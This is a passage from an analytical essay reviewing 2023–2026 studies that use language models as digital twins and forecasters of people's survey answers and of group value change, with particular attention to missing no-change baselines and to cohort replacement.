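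AI systems' forecasting skill seems more likely to carry over to groups than to individuals. These systems caught up with superforecasters first on questions about data series, such as economic statistics, and a country's average answers to a value question over time are also a data series. The General Social Survey, whose attitude questions researchers have used to test such forecasts, provides decades of these averages. But a survey that runs every year or two gives a model far fewer data points than a daily share price, and sampling error can easily hide changes between rounds.

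## Forecasting one person's later answers

The most direct test of forecasts for individuals is to hide a panel member's later answers and have a model predict them. Several teams ran such tests in 2026. But the best-known accuracy figures for simulated people come from filling in missing answers, which doesn't require knowing how people change.

### Filling in missing answers

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, used 68,846 Americans' answers to 3,699 General Social Survey questions from 1972 to 2021. They reduced every answer to agree or disagree. Their system represents each question's wording as 50 numbers derived from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. It also learns 50 numbers for each respondent and 50 for each survey year. A network combines all three sets to estimate the probability that a given person would agree with a given question in a given year.

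They scored the system by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When they hid individual answers at random, the system's AUC was 0.868. Matrix factorisation, an older method that uses patterns in the answers but not the wording of the questions, reached 0.856. The language model helped more when a question was missing for a whole year (0.862 against 0.807). For questions that nobody in the training data had answered, the system's AUC fell to 0.701.

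In some of these tests, the hidden year came after every year in which the system had seen answers to the question, and the AUC was still 0.852. But the system had the same person's other answers from the hidden year, so it was not forecasting later answers from earlier ones. Nobody in these repeated cross-sections answered in two different years, so the system had no individual change to learn from. When Kim and Lee shuffled the numbers for the survey years, the AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.849, while shuffling the numbers for respondents lowered it to 0.720. The system relied on how a person's answers fit together and made little use of the date.

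Newer systems mostly skip this training. A digital twin is a language model that receives one real person's record in its prompt and answers as that person would. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, which holds more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. They then asked the twins 183 questions kept out of the prompts. Longer records helped, with diminishing returns. With the full record, all three models they tried did better with a plain list of questions and answers than with a written summary of the person.

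The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, but this score includes partial credit for near misses, so it isn't the share of answers the twins got exactly right. If Hanna answers 5 on a seven-point scale and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 83 percent on that question. If people's answers were spread evenly over the seven points, a twin that always answered 4 would average 71 percent without using any information about them.

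Correlations across people are more informative, because a twin gets no credit for giving everyone the same answer. The best average correlation in the German study was 0.59, so the twins captured a good deal about who scores higher than whom.

Other twins have done much worse on this measure. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a 2025 evaluation by Peng and colleagues, who used an American dataset with about 500 answers per person and tested twins on 164 outcomes.

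| What the language model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 |
| The questions, but no facts about the person | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| The full record | 0.748 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved the predictions, and those facts improved little on predictions based only on how people generally respond. With the full record, the correlation across people between predicted and actual answers averaged only 0.197. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Many of these outcomes came from new experiments, whereas the German twins' prompts may have included answers to closely related questions.

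Organising the record better helps slightly. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model rewrite the records of 100 people from the same American dataset under three headings: background, way of making decisions, and preferences. This raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points over the raw record, and most of the gain came from the preferences section.

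### Accuracy relative to a person's own consistency

Since people often change their answers within minutes, even an excellent twin will miss some of them. Park and colleagues allowed for this in the best-known study of digital twins, which Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, and the team put the transcript, about 6,500 words long, into a language model's prompt. The participants also answered a set of survey questions twice, two weeks apart. The team then calculated

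$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the twin}}{\text{accuracy of the person's own answers, two weeks apart}}.$$

If Hanna repeats 80 percent of her answers after two weeks and her twin matches 66 percent of them, the twin scores 0.83. The interview-based twins also averaged 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the average to 0.86. On economic games, in which participants make choices about money, the twins scored 0.66.

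The adjustment is useful because matching 66 percent of Hanna's answers is a better result if she repeats only 80 percent of them herself than if she repeats them all. It also allows a fairer comparison between vague questions and clear ones.

Twins with only demographic facts scored 0.74, so two hours of interview added 0.09. A score of 0.83 therefore doesn't mean that the twin has captured 83 percent of what there is to know about a person. The score can also exceed 1. Suppose Hanna has a 90 percent chance of agreeing with a statement each time she is asked. Two of her answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always predicts "agree" will match 90 percent of her answers and score 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

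More importantly for forecasting, the denominator is the accuracy of the no-change baseline over two weeks. A score below 1 therefore means that the person's own earlier answer predicted the later one better than the twin did. This doesn't matter when the earlier answer is missing and filling it in is useful, but someone forecasting how Hanna's values will change usually has her earlier answers.

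Two weeks is also too short for much change. A twin with a perfect score would be an excellent copy of Hanna at 30 but could still be wrong about everything that had changed by 42.

### Dutch answers from 2023

Jia and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Dutch LISS panel. The models had to predict people's answers from 2023 and 2024 using only earlier ones. Each model received 34 background facts about the person, such as age, income bracket and household, either alone or with a written profile based on the person's survey answers. In some versions, it also received the past answers most relevant to the questions it had to predict.

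The table gives the share of answers that GPT-5.4 matched exactly on the core questions, which LISS repeats in successive waves.

| Information about the person | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% |
| Background facts and profile | 52.1% |
| Background facts, profile and relevant past answers | 53.1% |

Gemini scored highest, at 53.6 percent. For GPT-5.4, adding a person's past survey answers to the background facts raised the score by only 2.4 points. All three models finished training after 2023, so their training data may have included events that affected people's later answers, but with scores this low, that can't have helped much.

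The models did better at reproducing how answers were spread across the whole sample. On a measure where 0 means two distributions are identical, the gap between GPT-5.4's answers and people's fell from 0.530 without personal information to 0.306 with the fullest record. But the models were least accurate for people with unusual answers and on questions that divided people. They also failed almost completely to reproduce which respondents resembled one another. A twin of this kind would probably do worst for someone like Hanna, whose interest in adventure fell much further than average.

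Jia and colleagues did not report a no-change baseline, which would forecast that everyone answers as before. They explain that they left out comparisons that need the answers they were trying to predict, such as the most common answer in 2023. That justifies leaving out the most common answer, but not a person's own previous answer to a core question, which was often already on file. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models would have beaten the no-change baseline. Questions that LISS asked only once had no previous answer to use.

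### Dates and events in the prompt

A forecaster should expect a person's answers to differ over time. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether digital twins' answers also differ, using COVID-Dynamic, a study that questioned the same Americans in 16 waves during the pandemic. They gave language models each person's characteristics and survey responses, then asked the models to answer as that person would have at a particular wave. They also varied the information about time in the prompt, which could be a date, the state of the pandemic, or recent events. Some prompts gave a past date or made-up events.

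In the most detailed analysis, which covers the tenth wave, accuracy was mostly between 0.75 and 0.80, and information about time hardly affected it.

| Model | Lowest accuracy with any prompt about time | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.765 | 0.770 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.767 | 0.771 |

A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, did somewhat worse when the prompt contained a past date or invented events. Results across all waves were similar. When the team checked, the models usually recognised the dates and events, so they had processed the information even though it barely affected their accuracy.

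This may be because the models don't know how a date or event should change a particular person's answers, or because people's answers changed so little between waves that even a perfect understanding of the pandemic would not have helped. A no-change baseline, which repeats each person's previous answer, would help to separate these explanations, but Zhang and Ma's main results don't include one. A baseline score of 0.95 would mean there was little change for the models to miss, while a score of 0.60 would mean they failed to use information that mattered.

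The results with invented events slightly favour the first explanation. False information should hurt a model that relies on events, but it made almost no difference for three of the four models. The twins' predictions also tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. This is a reasonable way to limit errors when a model has little information about someone, but it hides the people whose answers are furthest from average.

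All of this concerns a single crisis. A model's failure to respond to dates over such a short period doesn't show how it would handle a gap of twelve years.

### Five waves and an eight-year gap

*Americans' Changing Lives* is a US panel that interviewed people in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) had language models predict people's 2019 answers from their earlier ones. This is the closest of these tests to Hanna's case because the last known answer came eight years before the one to predict.

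The questions cover much more than values. The team used a language model to go through 379 studies based on the panel and kept the variables that researchers had treated as outcomes. One example in the paper is how often someone talks on the telephone with friends, neighbours or relatives. The prompt lists the person's answers to related questions and then their earlier answers to this one, which were two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994 and once a day in 2001 and 2011. The model then has to fill in the person's answer for 2019.

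The best of 35 open models, Yi 1.5 34B, got 65 percent of the answers right. Ziems and colleagues don't report a no-change baseline, which would repeat the person's last answer, such as "once a day". That answer was in the prompt, and language models are good at continuing a pattern, so much of the 65 percent may come from copying. If 55 percent of people gave the same answer in 2019 as in 2011, the model beat copying by ten points. If 70 percent did, copying would have beaten the model. Without the actual percentage, the result doesn't show that the model predicted any change.

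Ziems and colleagues also estimated how much larger models would improve accuracy. Using 85 small models of the same design, they measured how loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, fell as training used more computing power. They then used the 35 larger models to relate loss to accuracy. Raising accuracy from 65 to 70 percent would require loss to fall by 0.36, which they estimate would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power. They put the upper limit on accuracy at 77 percent.

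That limit is doubtful. It appears to come from extending a straight line between loss and accuracy to zero loss. The best model's loss was 0.9, and if every reduction of 0.36 adds five points of accuracy, reducing the loss to zero adds 12.5 points and gives about 77 percent. But a model with zero loss would give every right answer a probability of 100 percent, so its accuracy would also be 100 percent. The relationship therefore can't stay linear all the way to zero loss. The real limit depends on how much of people's later answers anyone could predict, which can't be calculated from the line.

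The estimate of 1,000 times is also a long extrapolation. By a standard rule of thumb, training Yi 1.5 34B took about 7,000 times as much computing power as training the largest models in the controlled series. Ziems and colleagues advise treating such figures as rough magnitudes.

Their results also don't show what the best systems of late 2026 could do. They tested only base models, which haven't been further trained to act as chat assistants. They chose these because that further training tends to narrow the range of answers. The largest had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ziems and colleagues say their projections don't cover reasoning models or models that can search for information. On the other hand, the models came out after 2019, so their training data may have included some information about the years they were predicting.

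### An eight-week forecast with a no-change baseline

Lin, Yin and colleagues avoid several of these problems in a survey of consumer confidence they preregistered for autumn 2026. They report a no-change baseline, hold each person's starting level fixed and predict answers given after their language model's training cutoff. They asked five questions about the economy, such as whether people were better off than a year ago and whether it was a good time to buy large household items. Interviews began on 25 September, 23 October and 20 November, and 1,034 people answered all five questions each time.

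Their simulation, ConsumerSim, starts by assuming that nobody will change. It then works through each four-week interval in three steps.

1. The language model takes on the role of one participant, using that person's September answers, demographic details and economic circumstances, such as whether the person owns shares.
2. It compares two undated summaries of economic data and news, one from the start of the interval and one from the end, without being told which is which. For each question, it picks the summary with the better outlook, if there is one, and rates the difference as large or small.
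3. A fixed rule changes the person's answer in that direction with a certain probability. The basic probability is 30 percent for a large difference, about 2 percent for a small one and zero if there is none.

The forecasts use no survey answers from October or November, but they use news from those months, so nobody could have made them in September. They test whether the simulation can predict how people respond to known events, which is easier than also predicting the events.

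Between 68 and 85 percent of people repeated their answer after four weeks, depending on the question and the interval. On the four questions with a middle option, fewer than 4 percent moved from one side to the other.

The table compares forecasts of how each person's overall score would change over the full eight weeks. The error is the root-mean-square error, in points on the confidence index, and the skill scores use squared errors. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and actual change with the starting level held fixed.

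| Forecast | Error | Skill | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.10 | 0 | – |
| ConsumerSim | 27.72 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| Drift towards the mean | 25.14 | 0.25 | – |
| Regression on demographics and economic circumstances | 25.43 | 0.24 | 0.034 |
| The same regression with psychological traits and further financial details | 24.93 | 0.27 | 0.168 |

ConsumerSim beat the no-change baseline, but a simple rule that moved everyone towards the average did much better. The comparison is slightly unfair, because that rule and both regressions were fitted to other participants' actual November answers. A forecaster would have needed an earlier panel to fit them in time. Even so, most of the predictable change came from high scorers falling, low scorers rising, and a shift in the whole panel's mood.

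Squaring the correlation of 0.089 gives

$$0.089^2 \approx 0.008,$$

so ConsumerSim's forecasts account for about 0.8 percent of the variation in individual change that starting levels leave unexplained. The effect is probably real. Lin and colleagues swapped the forecasts at random among people with similar starting levels 1,000 times, and the true pairing gave a higher correlation than 999 of the swapped ones. But it is far too small to be useful for predicting what any one person will do.

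Noise in the individual changes is part of the reason, so the regression with psychological traits is a more realistic standard than a perfect correlation. Its correlation of 0.168 corresponds to about 2.8 percent of the variation. With only demographics and economic circumstances, the regression's correlation was 0.034, lower than ConsumerSim's, so the language model seems to have added some information about how people in different circumstances react to news. But when the team also gave ConsumerSim the psychological traits, its correlation fell to 0.040.

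The timing also suggests that ConsumerSim picks up reactions to news. Its forecasts had almost no correlation with individual change in the quiet first four weeks (0.005) and did slightly better in the next four (0.059), when Democrats won control of Congress and share prices fell. Over the full period, the correlation was 0.107 among people who followed economic news at least once a week and −0.012 among the 222 who followed it less often. That second group is so small that chance could explain the difference.

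ConsumerSim was much better at predicting how the gaps between groups would change. Across 14 comparisons, such as Democrats with Republicans and shareholders with everyone else, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.93. Without the three comparisons involving political parties, the correlation was 0.77. ConsumerSim predicted the right direction in 13 of the 14 comparisons but sometimes overestimated the size of the change. For example, it predicted that Democrats' confidence would rise by 18.3 points relative to Republicans', but the actual rise was 11.2.

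Averaging explains much of the contrast with the individual results. One person's score typically moved by about 29 points, much of it noise, but the average of 500 people has a standard error of about 1.3 points. An 11-point shift between two large groups is therefore easy to detect, even though it is small compared with the changes in most individuals' scores.

But the correlations of 0.089 for individuals and 0.93 for groups aren't directly comparable, because only the first is adjusted for starting levels. Without that adjustment, the correlation for individuals was 0.30. Some of the agreement for groups could also come from gaps that were narrowing anyway. Republicans and shareholders lost confidence relative to their comparison groups, and they had probably started out more confident. A forecast that every gap would shrink might have got many of the directions right.

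Only 52 percent of the 1,999 people who answered in September came back in November, and those who left may have changed more than those who stayed. More fundamentally, the survey measures economic sentiment over eight weeks, not values over years. ConsumerSim changes an answer only in response to news, so it would have no obvious way of predicting a slow change that starts in someone's private life.

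### Life outcomes and life events

The strong performance of a simple rule in Lin and colleagues' panel has a well-known precedent. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, many research teams used data from a long-running panel to predict how children from at-risk families would fare later. Complex machine-learning models barely beat a simple regression on a few facts about each family, including an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. This regression was a stricter benchmark than a language model with no information about the person. The challenge concerned circumstances such as hardship and school grades, not values, but it showed that a very detailed record doesn't guarantee a much better forecast.

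In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from a language model, though again for life events and not for values. They listed dated events from the lives of about 65,000 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, including school certificates, jobs, marriages, births and illnesses. They trained Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, to continue the lists. In the main test, they cut off each person's list at a random point and had the model predict the next event and the person's age when it happened.

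| Model | Right event | Right event and age | Average error in age when the event was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost (combines many decision trees) | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |

The language model beat XGBoost by only 3.4 points at predicting the kind of event. Most of its gain was in timing. When LifeSentence predicted the right event, it also got the age exactly right 57 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for XGBoost. Some events are easy to predict because they nearly always follow another, as the end of military service follows its start. All the models did worse for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together.

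Liu and colleagues don't report a no-change baseline, which would make little sense here because every test case has a next event. A more useful baseline would predict the most common next event for people of the same age with the same last event. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 61.6 percent comes from the usual order of events in German lives and how much from information about the individual.

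Better forecasts of events would help predict changes in values only if those events changed people's values by a predictable amount. When LifeSentence predicted when a named future event would happen, it was off by an average of 4.2 years. A similar model trained on Dutch lives might have given a forecaster in 2008 a rough idea of when Hanna would have a child. But childbirth, like the other events that Haehner and colleagues studied, had only small, short-lived average effects on personality.

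## Forecasting how groups' values change

A forecast for all Dutch women of Hanna's age doesn't depend on her private reasons for losing interest in adventure, because individual changes largely cancel out in the average. One woman grows cautious after a divorce while another takes up climbing. Careless answers largely cancel out too, as with ConsumerSim's groups. If half a population agrees with a statement, a sample of 1,500 people typically misses the true figure by about 1.3 percentage points. The change between two independent samples of that size has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a trend of one point a year is hard to detect after two years but obvious after ten.

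Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If a survey moves online and everyone answers a little more frankly, the average shifts, and a larger sample won't correct it.

### Change without anyone changing

A group's average can also move because its membership changes. Older people die, younger people reach adulthood, and if their views differ, the average shifts even if nobody has changed their mind. Sociologists call this generational or cohort replacement. A cohort is the set of people born in a given period.

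Suppose we ask a town's 1,000 adults, who come from two cohorts, whether they approve of something. Twenty years later, 300 members of the older cohort have died and 300 more members of the younger cohort have become adults.

| | Older cohort | Younger cohort | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 600 people, 40% approve | 400 people, 70% approve | 52% |
| Later, if nobody changes | 300 people, 40% approve | 700 people, 70% approve | 61% |
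| Later, if approval falls in both cohorts | 300 people, 35% approve | 700 people, 65% approve | 56% |

If nobody changes, the no-change baseline predicts every individual correctly but misses the town's average by nine points. In the last row, approval falls by five points in each cohort but rises in the town as a whole.

The change in the average splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \sum_c (w'_c - w_c)\,\bar{y}_c + \sum_c \bar{w}_c\,(y'_c - y_c)$$

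Here $w_c$ is a cohort's share of the population and $y_c$ its approval rate. A prime marks the later survey, and a bar marks the average of the two surveys. The left-hand sum is replacement and the right-hand sum is change within cohorts. In the last row of the table, the sums are +9 and −5, which add up to the four-point rise.

Replacement is the easier part to forecast, because most of the people who will be adults in twelve years are adults now, and researchers can already survey them. The forecaster has to estimate deaths and migration, which demographers do fairly well, and guess the views of people who are still children.

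### Age, period and cohort

Change within cohorts has two possible sources. An age effect comes from growing older, and a period effect comes from the times and reaches people of every age. Differences between cohorts that come from when people were born and raised are cohort effects. As with the Dutch panel, the data alone can't fully separate them. Suppose acceptance of something changes by $a$ points per year of age, $p$ points per calendar year and $c$ points per year of birth:

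$$y = a\,(\text{year} - \text{birth year}) + p \cdot \text{year} + c \cdot \text{birth year} + \text{constant}$$

Adding any number to both $a$ and $c$ and subtracting it from $p$ leaves $y$ unchanged for everyone in every year. Here is an invented example.

| | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1950 | 40% accept | 50% accept |
| Born in 1980 | 60% accept | 70% accept |

Perhaps changes in society raised everyone's acceptance by a point a year, age had no effect, and people born in 1980 are 20 points more accepting than those born in 1950. Or perhaps changes in society had no effect and people gain a point with each year of age, in which case those born in 1980 are 50 points more accepting than those born in 1950 were at the same age. Both explanations fit all four numbers.

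The explanations also give the same forecasts for 2030, 60 and 80 percent, as long as every trend continues. But suppose the forecaster expects one to stop, such as the effect of a campaign that ended in 2020. If the campaign caused the rise, acceptance should stay at 50 and 70 percent, whereas if ageing caused it, acceptance should keep rising.

A sudden break in the trend would help settle the matter. If acceptance jumps at every age in a single year, something about that year presumably caused it. More steady growth wouldn't settle it, so the forecaster needs an outside assumption, such as that ageing has no effect on the attitude after the mid-twenties. Kiley and Vaisey found that most American attitudes fluctuate around settled positions, which gives that assumption some support, at least over four years.

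### How much of the change is replacement?

If adults' attitudes are mostly settled, replacement should account for much of the lasting change in a society's attitudes. Hout (2022), in *America’s Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, separated change between birth cohorts from change within them for 283 General Social Survey variables from 1972 to 2018. He discusses the sociologist James Davis's description of opinion in the Reagan years as "conservative weather" in a liberalising climate. The last row of the town's table shows how this can happen, with people moving one way while replacement moves the average the other way.

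But replacement can't explain most of the best-known change in the survey. The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" rose from 42 percent in 2010 to 57 percent in 2018. In 2021, acceptance was 26 points higher among people under 30 than among those aged 65 and over. Over eight years, roughly one adult in seven is new. If newcomers were 26 points more accepting than the people they replaced, replacement added about four points to the average, and even a 40-point gap would have added less than six. So most of the 15-point rise must have come from people who were already adults changing their answers. The balance between replacement and individual change evidently differs a lot from one attitude to another, so a forecaster has to estimate it for each.

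### Sixteen American attitudes

An experiment published in February 2026 tested whether language models can forecast such averages, as part of a proposal to align AI with the values people are forecast to hold. The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct General Social Survey results up to 2010 and asked it to predict the 2024 results. The table shows the share of people choosing the answer that the researchers classed as liberal.

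| Answer | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of the ban on school prayer | 44% | 46% | 46% |
| Rejects the idea that women are unsuited to politics | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| Too little spending on education | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| Favours gun permits | 74% | 72% | 70% |
| Calls self liberal | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Too little spending on the environment | 57% | 60% | 66% |
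| Too little spending on health | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| Most people try to be fair | 38% | 40% | 46% |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Premarital sex is not wrong | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Government should reduce inequality | 42% | 45% | 54% |
| Government should help the poor | 28% | 30% | 39% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |
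| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Too little spending on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |

The model missed by 6.4 points on average, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change, for a skill score of about 0.30. Nearly half of that advantage comes from the items on health spending and marijuana. On the other 14 items, the model never predicted a change of more than three points, although nine of them changed by at least eight.

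The written results count 15 of the 16 predicted directions as correct, but the accompanying table marks two as wrong, which leaves 14. The model predicted that opposition to the death penalty would fall, but it rose. It also predicted that more people would call themselves liberal, but that share stayed the same. Predicting a rise in every share would have been correct for 13 of the 16.

Adding five points to every share would have given an average error of 6.9, and adding eight would have given 6.1, slightly better than the model. Nobody in 2010 could have known that eight was the right number, but a general expectation of liberalisation could produce most of the model's score without any understanding of particular attitudes. The experiment's methods include straight-line extrapolation and two other standard time-series forecasts, but the published results for these items compare the model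 only with a forecast of no change.

The forecast also wasn't a true 2010 forecast, because the model's training text ran to September 2021 and so covered most of the period. Oddly, this doesn't seem to have helped much. For five of the items, the results also give the survey's 2018 figure, which was public well before the cutoff. Repeating the 2018 figures would have missed the 2024 ones by 4.6 points on average, while the model missed by 9.8. On spending on racial issues, it forecast 37 percent for 2024, although the 2018 figure was already 56. Either the model had not memorised these numbers or the prompt's older data kept it from using them.

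A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, before the 2024 interviews began. It was given figures for acceptance of same-sex relations through 2021, when acceptance was 62 percent. It predicted 69 percent for 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 72. The survey result was 55 percent, so a forecast of no change would have been off by seven points, half of GPT-4o's error. Its forecast for marijuana was closer, at 73 percent when the actual figure was 68.5, but that figure was also outside its interval of 70 to 76.

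The model was overconfident more generally. Across 17 items, its 50 percent intervals contained the 2024 result 8 times, about as often as expected, but its 80 percent intervals contained it only 10 times instead of the expected 13 or 14. The intervals allowed enough for ordinary misses but too little for large ones. They were then widened by 21 percent, a figure chosen to fit the same 2024 results, so only later surveys can show whether the correction works. The corrected forecasts already look doubtful. The interval for acceptance of same-sex relations in 2030 starts at 57 percent, above the level the survey had just measured, and the interval for support for legal marijuana in 2050 extends to 103 percent.

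### A reversal or a new way of asking?

GPT-4o's large miss may partly reflect the survey's move away from face-to-face interviews. The table shows GPT-4o's results beside the dates of that change, which come from *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample* by NORC, the organisation that runs the survey.

| Year | Main method | Same-sex relations "not wrong at all" |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Face to face | 57% |
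| 2021 | Web, some telephone | 62% |
| 2022 | Mixed | 61% |
| 2024 | Mixed | 55% |

*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares answers given face to face or by telephone with web answers on 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024. On 70 percent of the questions, the web answers were further from the 2016–18 results, even after adjustment for demographic differences. Some of the rise between 2018 and 2021 may therefore have come from the switch to the web.

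The later fall is harder to explain that way, because acceptance fell by six points between 2022 and 2024 while the method hardly changed. NORC assigned 57 percent of the eventual respondents to try the web version first in 2022 and 54 percent in 2024, according to *modesequence*, a documentation page for the survey's data.

Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji's *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (2026) found a similar turn in data that has always been collected online. From 2021 to 2024, 2.5 million American respondents rated their preferences between groups and took a timed sorting test meant to capture more automatic associations. Anti-gay bias had been falling since 2007, but in the new data it rose on both measures. The respondents were volunteers, so their average isn't the national average, although the researchers weighted each month's sample to the same demographic mix. AlterNet's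 *Anti-gay bias surging 'sharply' among least expected groups* also cites Gallup figures in which the share of Americans who find homosexuality morally acceptable fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2023.

The reversal was probably real, though its size is uncertain and nobody yet knows whether it will last. Generational replacement was still pushing acceptance up, so it did not cause the reversal. In the General Social Survey, acceptance fell by between 7 and 10 points in every age group from 2021 to 2024. Charlesworth and colleagues found that bias rose more among younger respondents, whose bias had previously fallen the most. But acceptance among Americans under 30, even after falling ten points, was 69 percent, higher than in any other age group. The Survey Center on American Life's *Newsletter January 22, 2026* (2026) argues that young Americans have not abandoned support for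 gay rights.

Statistical models also failed to predict the change in trend. Time-series models that Charlesworth and Banaji had fitted to data from 2007 to 2015 predicted the next few years accurately, but the updated models predicted that bias would keep falling after 2020. Accuracy during a steady trend is little evidence of how well a method will do when the trend ends, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

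### Chinese and American groups

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave language models news as well as past answers, hoping that events would show when values were about to shift. They grouped respondents to the World Values Survey, a repeated cross-section covering many countries, by sex, age, education and income, which gave 28 groups in China and 23 in the United States. A group's answer to a question was the option that most of its members chose. The models predicted these answers for 2018 in China and 2017 in the United States from the answers in the previous wave, about six years earlier.

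The news pool contained 1,107 events for China and 595 for the United States. For each question, the system found the three events whose descriptions best matched the kind of value involved, such as religion or security. A language model wrote a short note on how those events might have changed a group's answers, and the forecasting model took the note and the previous answer as input.

Accuracy here combines exact matches on multiple-choice questions with partial credit for near misses on ten-point scales. For questions asked in all three waves, the best result for Chinese groups was 81.8 percent, from Qwen3-14B, an open model that the team had also trained on changes between the two earlier waves. The trained model scored 71.2 percent without the news, and the untrained model scored 59.8 percent with only a description of the group. For American groups, the best result was 80.2 percent,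 from GLM4-9B, compared with 76.1 percent without the news and 54.1 percent with only the description.

The team also varied the inputs without any extra training.

| Information in the prompt | China (Qwen3-14B) | US (GLM4-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the group | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| Description and previous answer | 67.3% | 58.0% |
| The same, with three events matched to the value | 72.2% | 60.9% |
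| The same, with three events matched to the question's wording | 58.2% | 46.5% |
| The same, with three random events | 49.6% | 43.9% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that both history and well-chosen events help. But their results don't include a forecast that copies the group's previous answer, which was available for every question. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 81.8 percent is good. Copying would beat every model in the study if 85 percent of majority answers stayed the same between waves, but if only 65 percent did, the best models would have predicted a good deal of real change.

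The results with random events suggest that the missing comparison matters. Irrelevant news pushed both models below the scores they got with no history, so they must often have changed a previous answer that was still correct. Irrelevant news would not affect a rule that copies the previous answer, and part of what the models learned in training may have been to copy it too.

Majority answers are also a crude measure of change. If a group's support for an option grows from 51 to 95 percent, the majority answer stays the same, but a drop from 51 to 49 percent counts as a reversal. In small groups, chance alone can produce reversals. If 60 percent of a population prefers one of two options, a random sample of seven people will show a majority for the other one 29 percent of the time.

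Pi and colleagues report that the American group whose values shifted most was young women with medium education and high incomes, but that group had only 7 members in the earlier wave and 18 in the later one. They also found that values changed more in American groups than in Chinese ones. Sampling noise could account for some of that difference, because 8 of the 23 American groups had fewer than 30 members in at least one of the two waves, compared with 5 of the 28 Chinese groups.

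The groups also don't contain the same people over time. "Young" means 18 to 44, so an American woman of 42 in 2011 had left the young groups by 2017. A shift in such a group reflects both people changing their minds and people entering or leaving the group. Developers trained the models after the target waves, and the team used events from between the waves, so nobody could have made this forecast at the time of the earlier survey.

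### Would a model from 2019 have foreseen the split over COVID-19?

In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) tested whether the original GPT-3 could predict how American liberals and conservatives would divide over the coronavirus pandemic. Its training text ended in October 2019, so it included nothing about the pandemic. Each prompt introduced a strong liberal or a strong conservative, briefly explained that there was a new coronavirus, and named one of 49 issues, such as whether face masks should be mandatory. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "I believe this is a". The researchers used several wordings per issue and collected 500 completions per prompt, for a total of 179,000 answers. They then measured whether answers to the liberal or the conservative prompts were more favourable.

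The model got the direction of the partisan gap right on 84 percent of the issues. Its simulated liberals were more willing to be vaccinated and wear masks, and its simulated conservatives were more likely to want people to choose for themselves. When asked for reasons, the conservatives more often mentioned personal freedom and distrust of the government.

These directions weren't obvious in advance. Psychologists have associated conservatism with fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. GPT-3 got some of the directions wrong in the way this evidence would suggest. The conservatives it simulated were more afraid of the virus than the simulated liberals, often describing it as a foreign weapon, and were more supportive of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants.

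The test gave GPT-3 a lot of help that a real forecaster wouldn't have had, though. The earliest polls showed little partisan division, but GPT-3 didn't have to predict that the pandemic would become political, because the prompt called it one of the biggest political issues and said there was "a lot of controversy" about the question. The model only had to predict which side each party would take. The researchers also chose the issues after they knew that masks and vaccine mandates would matter.

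Many of the 49 issues are variations on whether the government should require something, so they shouldn't be counted as separate successes. A rule that liberals favour public-health requirements and conservatives oppose them would have been right on most of the issues, including the vaccination checks that GPT-3 got wrong. The experiment is good evidence that old text contains information about how groups will react to a new issue. It doesn't show how large the gap between the groups will be or how either group's values will change over time.

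### Prediction or persona?

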